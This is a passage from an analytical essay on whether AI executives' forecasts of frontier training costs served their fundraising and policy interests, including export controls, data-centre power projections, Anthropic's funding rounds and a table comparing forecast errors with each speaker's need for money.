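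Altman returned to the subject in India in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had made training look cheap. Storyboard18 reports that he said people had perhaps taken his remark out of context, but that he still thought "to stay on frontier of pre-trained models, is expensive". DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only one final run, on hardware that had cost far more, so it doesn't really prove him wrong. A small team with a limited budget still had little chance of keeping up.

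High forecasts were also a poor way to scare off the most important competitors. Google and Meta could afford a $10 billion model much more easily than Anthropic could, and Amodei had admitted to Patel that Anthropic might not keep up. If he had wanted to protect his company from larger rivals, arguing that clever researchers mattered more than money would have worked better.

### Export controls and power plants

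Company leaders used the forecasts mostly in arguments about policy. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei defended American limits on selling advanced chips to China. DeepSeek had just trained a strong model cheaply, which critics could say made the limits pointless. Amodei replied that it made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

Amodei's argument for export controls depends on future training costs being high. If AI smarter than almost all humans needs millions of chips, a country that can't buy them will have trouble building it, and smuggling that many would be hard. If a few thousand chips are enough, export controls are much less useful. 404 Media noted that Amodei expected several American companies to have the chips and money to build such a system. He thought export controls should settle whether Chinese companies could get them too.

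The essay is the clearest case of a speaker choosing numbers that suited his argument. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which made DeepSeek's $5.6 million look less remarkable. He also put the cost of far more capable AI at tens of billions, which made chips look decisive. The two figures describe different systems and can both be right.

Export controls might also help Anthropic directly, by slowing its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, made that kind of accusation. An Nvidia spokesperson told Big Technology that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an outrageous lie. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026)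 describes another attack by Amodei on Nvidia's sales to China and points out that Nvidia is an investor in Anthropic. A chief executive thinking only about raising money would not have criticized an investor.

Anthropic also used its forecasts to ask for faster construction in the United States. *Build AI in America* (July 2025) argues that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028 and that the country must remove regulatory obstacles to supply it. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic projected that it would need a two-gigawatt data centre to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. It contrasted the 400 gigawatts of power capacity that China had added the year before with the several dozen added in the United States.

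These projections can be turned into dollars with Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt and Amodei's later estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion for using a gigawatt for a year:

| Year | Data centre for one model | Capital cost | A 120-day run on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 gigawatts | $100 billion | $7 billion to $10 billion |
| 2028 | 5 gigawatts | $250 billion | $16 billion to $25 billion |

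The 2027 row matches the $100 billion clusters that Amodei had mentioned to Fridman eight months earlier, so Anthropic didn't raise its figure when it wanted something from the government. It may have estimated the national total more generously. It expected frontier training in the United States to need 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2028, as much as four or five companies would use if each built a five-gigawatt site. A national forecast makes a better case for new power lines than a forecast for one company, but it holds only if every competitor keeps up.

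Anthropic later repeated the forecast in a promise to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres. It now expected the 50 gigawatts "over the next several years" instead of by 2028, and said a single model would need gigawatts "soon". This vaguer wording is harder to prove wrong, but the promise could cost Anthropic a lot of money if the forecast is right.

### Reasons to give a lower number

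Large figures can also deter investors. According to the notes for the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down in its early days. They may have had reasons other than the size of the request, but asking for an enormous sum clearly didn't make it easy to raise money.

A cheap rival makes such a request even harder. Anthropic was raising $3.5 billion when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, at a price Big Technology puts at a fortieth of its peers'. Nvidia's shares fell 17% the following Monday. Amodei had argued to Lightspeed, the venture capital firm leading the round, that some of DeepSeek's innovations would work even better at a larger scale, and Lightspeed wired Anthropic $1 billion that same Monday. Ravi Mhatre, the Lightspeed partner responsible, called the decision extraordinarily stressful.

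Forecasts of training costs may have mattered less to investors than one might think. Mhatre explained how he valued Anthropic without mentioning the future price of a training run. He estimated that AI able to do knowledge work could create a market of $15 trillion to $20 trillion, and worked backwards to what the company might be worth. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, didn't mention that price either, and said he'd had essentially no data and had to judge the people.

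Speakers could also prefer small numbers when spending looked like a loss. Musk had said that competing cost about $10 billion a year, but he dismissed a report that xAI was losing $1 billion a month. OpenAI gave investors a projection far below the trillions that Altman mentioned to reporters at about the same time, which suggests that raising money did not always push the figures up.

Anthropic's interests changed as it grew. In 2023 it needed money to compete. By early 2026 it had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, and Amodei was presenting it as more careful than its competitors. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some companies were committing "$100 billion here or $100 billion there" because it sounded cool. Over the same period, the growth he expected fell from tenfold a year to about threefold. The lower figure suited a company that wanted to look prudent,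 but one would also expect it from someone who had spent three years watching real prices.

### Words, contracts and share sales

The best argument that these leaders were sincere is that they acted on their predictions. Anthropic and OpenAI signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which could ruin them if demand fell short, and people rarely take such a risk to support a sales pitch. However, the contracts mostly date from 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 2023. Amodei also chose not to order enough computing capacity for tenfold growth, so his spending is better evidence that he believed his cautious forecasts than that he believed his boldest ones.

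Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On 4 June 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, said that "a really big upfront cost" of training and running models would push frontier companies towards the stock market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) notes that Anthropic had announced its confidential filing three days earlier. She was therefore explaining why people should buy shares that Anthropic hoped to sell, so her words alone are weak evidence. The filing is better evidence, because a company that lists its shares has to publish its accounts, and one that had been exaggerating its costs would be unlikely to choose that.

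### Do the errors follow the interests?

If needing money led the leaders to inflate their forecasts, those who needed it most should have made the largest errors and hedged the least.

| Speaker | Need for outside money | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | High | Several billion dollars for a model in 2025 | About $490 million for the largest known final run |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | High | Inflection to train models 100 times larger within 18 months | Inflection left the race after six months |
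| Suleyman, September 2023 | High | No $10 billion run for at least five years | Correct so far |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Low | Almost ten times Llama 3's computing for Llama 4 | About 1.4 times |
| Musk, July 2024 | High for xAI | Grok 3 by the end of 2024 | Seven weeks late |
| Altman, 2023 to 2025 | Very high | No dated price for a run | Nothing to check |

The speakers' need to raise money does not match the errors in their forecasts well. Zuckerberg could pay for Meta's models from its advertising revenue, yet his forecast for Llama 4 was about seven times too high. Amodei's figure for 2025 was about six times too high if "several billion" means $3 billion and he was talking about final runs. Altman was seeking more money than any of the others but never gave a dated price for a run.

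Zuckerberg hedged more about the long term and rarely gave a year for a predicted cost, but with so few speakers, temperament could explain the difference just as well as financial interests. Amodei also expressed doubts about scaling, and Musk, who ran a listed company as Zuckerberg did, hedged much less.

The direction of an error is not enough to show whether a speaker's interests shaped a prediction. In one interview, Suleyman claimed that Inflection's chips could produce enormous models and denied that anyone would soon need $10 billion for a training run. Both claims helped Inflection, which had raised about $1.5 billion and couldn't have paid for a $10 billion run. The first claim was far too high, but the second has held up.

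Sincere enthusiasts and salesmen both often forecast too high, so a forecast that was too high is only weak evidence of salesmanship. Suppose an enthusiast's forecast is too high eight times in ten and a salesman's nine times in ten. If we start by thinking the two are equally likely, learning that a forecast was too high raises the chance that it came from a salesman from 50% to only 53%.

Completely honest company leaders may also tend to overestimate, because people who believe that larger models will be much better are more likely to start companies that train them, and investors are more likely to fund those people. Amodei's belief came before his financial interest. He told Big Technology that he was strongly influenced by the "very smooth trends" he saw in speech recognition experiments at Baidu, the Chinese search company he joined in 2014, more than six years before he helped found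 Anthropic. His financial interest may still have made him slower to question the belief.

Benjamin Todd, a writer who also makes forecasts for a research panel, made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scoring 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

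Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue, so his review doesn't directly test forecasts of training costs. In August 2023, Amodei's deadline for $1 billion models was at most 16 months away. If he meant final runs, and one had cost more than $1 billion by December 2026, it took up to 40 months, or two and a half times as long, which is still within Todd's range of one to three times.

Revenue forecasts are a better test of whether speakers exaggerated to promote their companies, because investors care more about revenue than about the price of a training run. These forecasts, too, were usually too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Amodei planned for less than tenfold growth at Anthropic, but its sales grew faster than even the tenfold rate.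 Todd, who had no AI company to promote, gave a median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 and now suspects it was too high. So forecasts don't always err in the direction that would serve the forecaster's interests.

### Forecasts that raise money

People who hear a forecast of training costs can help make it true. If investors believe that competing will take $1 billion, they may provide that much. The company then buys more computing power and spends more on training its models, and its competitors raise their own budgets in response. Amodei described part of this cycle on the Dwarkesh Podcast when he said that companies without revenue couldn't raise money or make the deals that supply the next year's computing power.

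Anthropic's funding shows how far the cycle can go. In the spring of 2023 it was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to AIwire. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion in one round at a valuation of $965 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, $65 billion would last about 20 months.

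By 2026 investors could look at Anthropic's sales, which explain the money much better than anything Amodei said in 2023. His early forecasts mattered most when investors had little other evidence. But because a speaker's forecasts can help raise the money, a correct forecast of spending is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast of something the speaker can't influence.

The effect also has limits. Money can't immediately produce chips or power plants, and Inflection's $1.3 billion round didn't help it train the models Suleyman had promised. A high price can even make an expensive run unnecessary by encouraging researchers to look for cheaper methods, like those OpenAI used for GPT-5.

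A company that raises money on the strength of a forecast also doesn't have to spend it on a single run. It divides its computing between experiments, customers and many models. Such forecasts should therefore be more likely to produce large budgets and clusters than expensive final runs. By the end of 2026, budgets and clusters had indeed come much closer to the predicted sums than any known final run had.
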